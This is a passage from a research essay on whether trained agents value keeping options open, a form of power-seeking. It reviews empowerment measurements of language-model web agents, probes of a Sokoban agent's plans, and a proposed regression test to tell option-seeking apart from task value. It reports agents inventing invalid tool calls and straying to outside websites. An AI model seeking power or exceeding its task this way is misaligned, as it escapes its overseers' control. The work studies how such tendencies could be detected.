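The correlation does not show that the agents value options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that this kind of mutual information is well defined for any agent, including one that maximises an arbitrary reward. In the three-branch world, counting only later states, an agent that always has the same task scores 0 bits at Start because it takes the same branch every time. An agent that solves a new random task in each episode scores 1.38 bits, and one that picks branches at random scores 1.58. The score depends on how varied the agent's actions are and how easily their results can be told apart, not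 on whether the agent prefers Hub.

Song and colleagues found cases where varied but incompetent behaviour raised a model's empowerment. In one set of customer-service tasks, smaller models invented invalid tool calls and received many different error messages, which gave them higher empowerment than a larger model. In WebArena's copy of Reddit, one Qwen model went to outside websites in about 40 per cent of its attempts, and its empowerment was high although it did badly on the tasks.

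In their most suggestive experiment, an agent on a modified shop-administration site had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory did so in 137 of 182 attempts. The average empowerment estimate was 0.27 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment cannot be negative, but the estimate can.) The difference was significant for passwords but not for usernames.

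WebArena gives no reward for logging in, but the agent could not do its tasks without it, so the tasks can explain why it logs in. Song and colleagues propose the measure as a way to detect influential actions and state that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power. To show power-seeking, they would need agents that logged in when the task did not require it.

### Probing a network's internal features

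The closest recent work on internal features concerns planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that was not programmed to plan. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations from 3,000 recorded episodes. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether and from which direction the agent would step onto it, and in which direction the agent would push a box off it. The researchers could use these predictions to draw the agent's intended route and the path of each box. They also compared the probes with a baseline to check that the information came from the network's own features, not from computation by the probes.

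An option measure depends on all the routes that remain available, whereas an intended route, like the occupancy measure of a single skill, is a property of one policy. At Hub, a network that encoded only its plan would represent the door it was about to open and could ignore the other three.

Sokoban would be a good place to look for more evidence, because a box in a corner can never come out, so one careless push removes many future positions. The same method could test whether the network represents, for each square, whether a given box can still get there. A positive result would also have a narrower explanation, since the agent needs to know whether a box can still reach its target to solve the puzzle. Evidence for a general measure would have to include squares without targets, where the box's access doesn't affect the reward.

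### A test that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to compare a task-trained critic with exactly calculated empowerment, option counts and POWER. None of the work above does, though such a study may exist under another name. The comparison would take little compute, because all three measures are easy to calculate in a small world.

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* has a suitable environment. Its actor-critic agents have five actions in a gridworld where moves sometimes slip sideways, and they train on every possible goal cell in turn. The test would leave out the paper's pretraining on empowerment and compare the trained critic with the measures. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives empowerment, and a search gives the option count. One can estimate POWER by solving the gridworld for 1,000 random reward functions and averaging the results.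 The standard error for Hub would then be about 0.005, far less than the 0.13 gap between Hub and Fork.

The obvious analysis is to correlate the critic's output with each measure. But a perfectly accurate critic may correlate with empowerment simply because the tasks reward well-connected places. The regression therefore has to include the correct value for the task, $V^\pi(s)$, which one can also calculate exactly:

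$$\hat V(s)=b_0+b_1V^{\pi}(s)+b_2\,\mathfrak E(s)+b_3\,C(s)+b_4\,\text{POWER}(s)+\text{error}$$

An accurate critic would have $b_1$ close to 1 and the last three coefficients close to 0. A positive coefficient on an option measure would mean that the critic values states with many options more than its task justifies. Whether the correct values themselves follow an option measure depends on the tasks and can be checked without training a network.

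The test worlds also need states where the measures differ, such as a Hub whose moves fail a quarter of the time, a room with a 32-setting dial, and states with redundant buttons. In the original three-branch world, the correlations between empowerment, option count and POWER at Hub, Fork and Passage are all at least 0.97, so a critic that matched one would match them all.

Several controls would make the results easier to interpret:

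- An untrained network of the same design shows how much a probe can extract from the shape of the input alone.
- A critic that trains on a skill classifier's score shows what success would look like. Ji and colleagues prove that the average output of such a critic over all skills is a lower bound on empowerment, so the regression should detect it.
- The reward must not include an entropy bonus. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic pay the agent for varied actions, and their critics learn to value this variety much as a maximum occupancy agent does.
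- Each arrangement in the table of four cases needs its own critics, because they predict different results in the same world.

Testing a critic on new branches could show whether it learned a general measure or memorised a few values. A critic trained on branches with one, two and four doors might have memorised the values 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8. If it had learned POWER as a function of the number of doors, it should give about 0.75 to a new branch with three doors and 0.89 to one with eight.

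A separate experiment would test the policy. A trained agent would be given a task in which the best room behind Hub and the best room behind Fork both have a reward of 0.9, and every move is reliable, so Hub's other rooms are not useful as a fallback. Neither branch is then better for the task. An agent that still chose Hub might be seeking options, or it might have a habit, since Hub was the right choice in four of the seven training tasks. Swapping the appearance of the branches would separate these explanations, because the entrance that looks like Hub would then have two doors behind it and the one that looks like Fork would have four. An agent with a learned liking for Hub would choose the entrance that looks like Hub, while an agent using a general option measure would choose the one with four doors.
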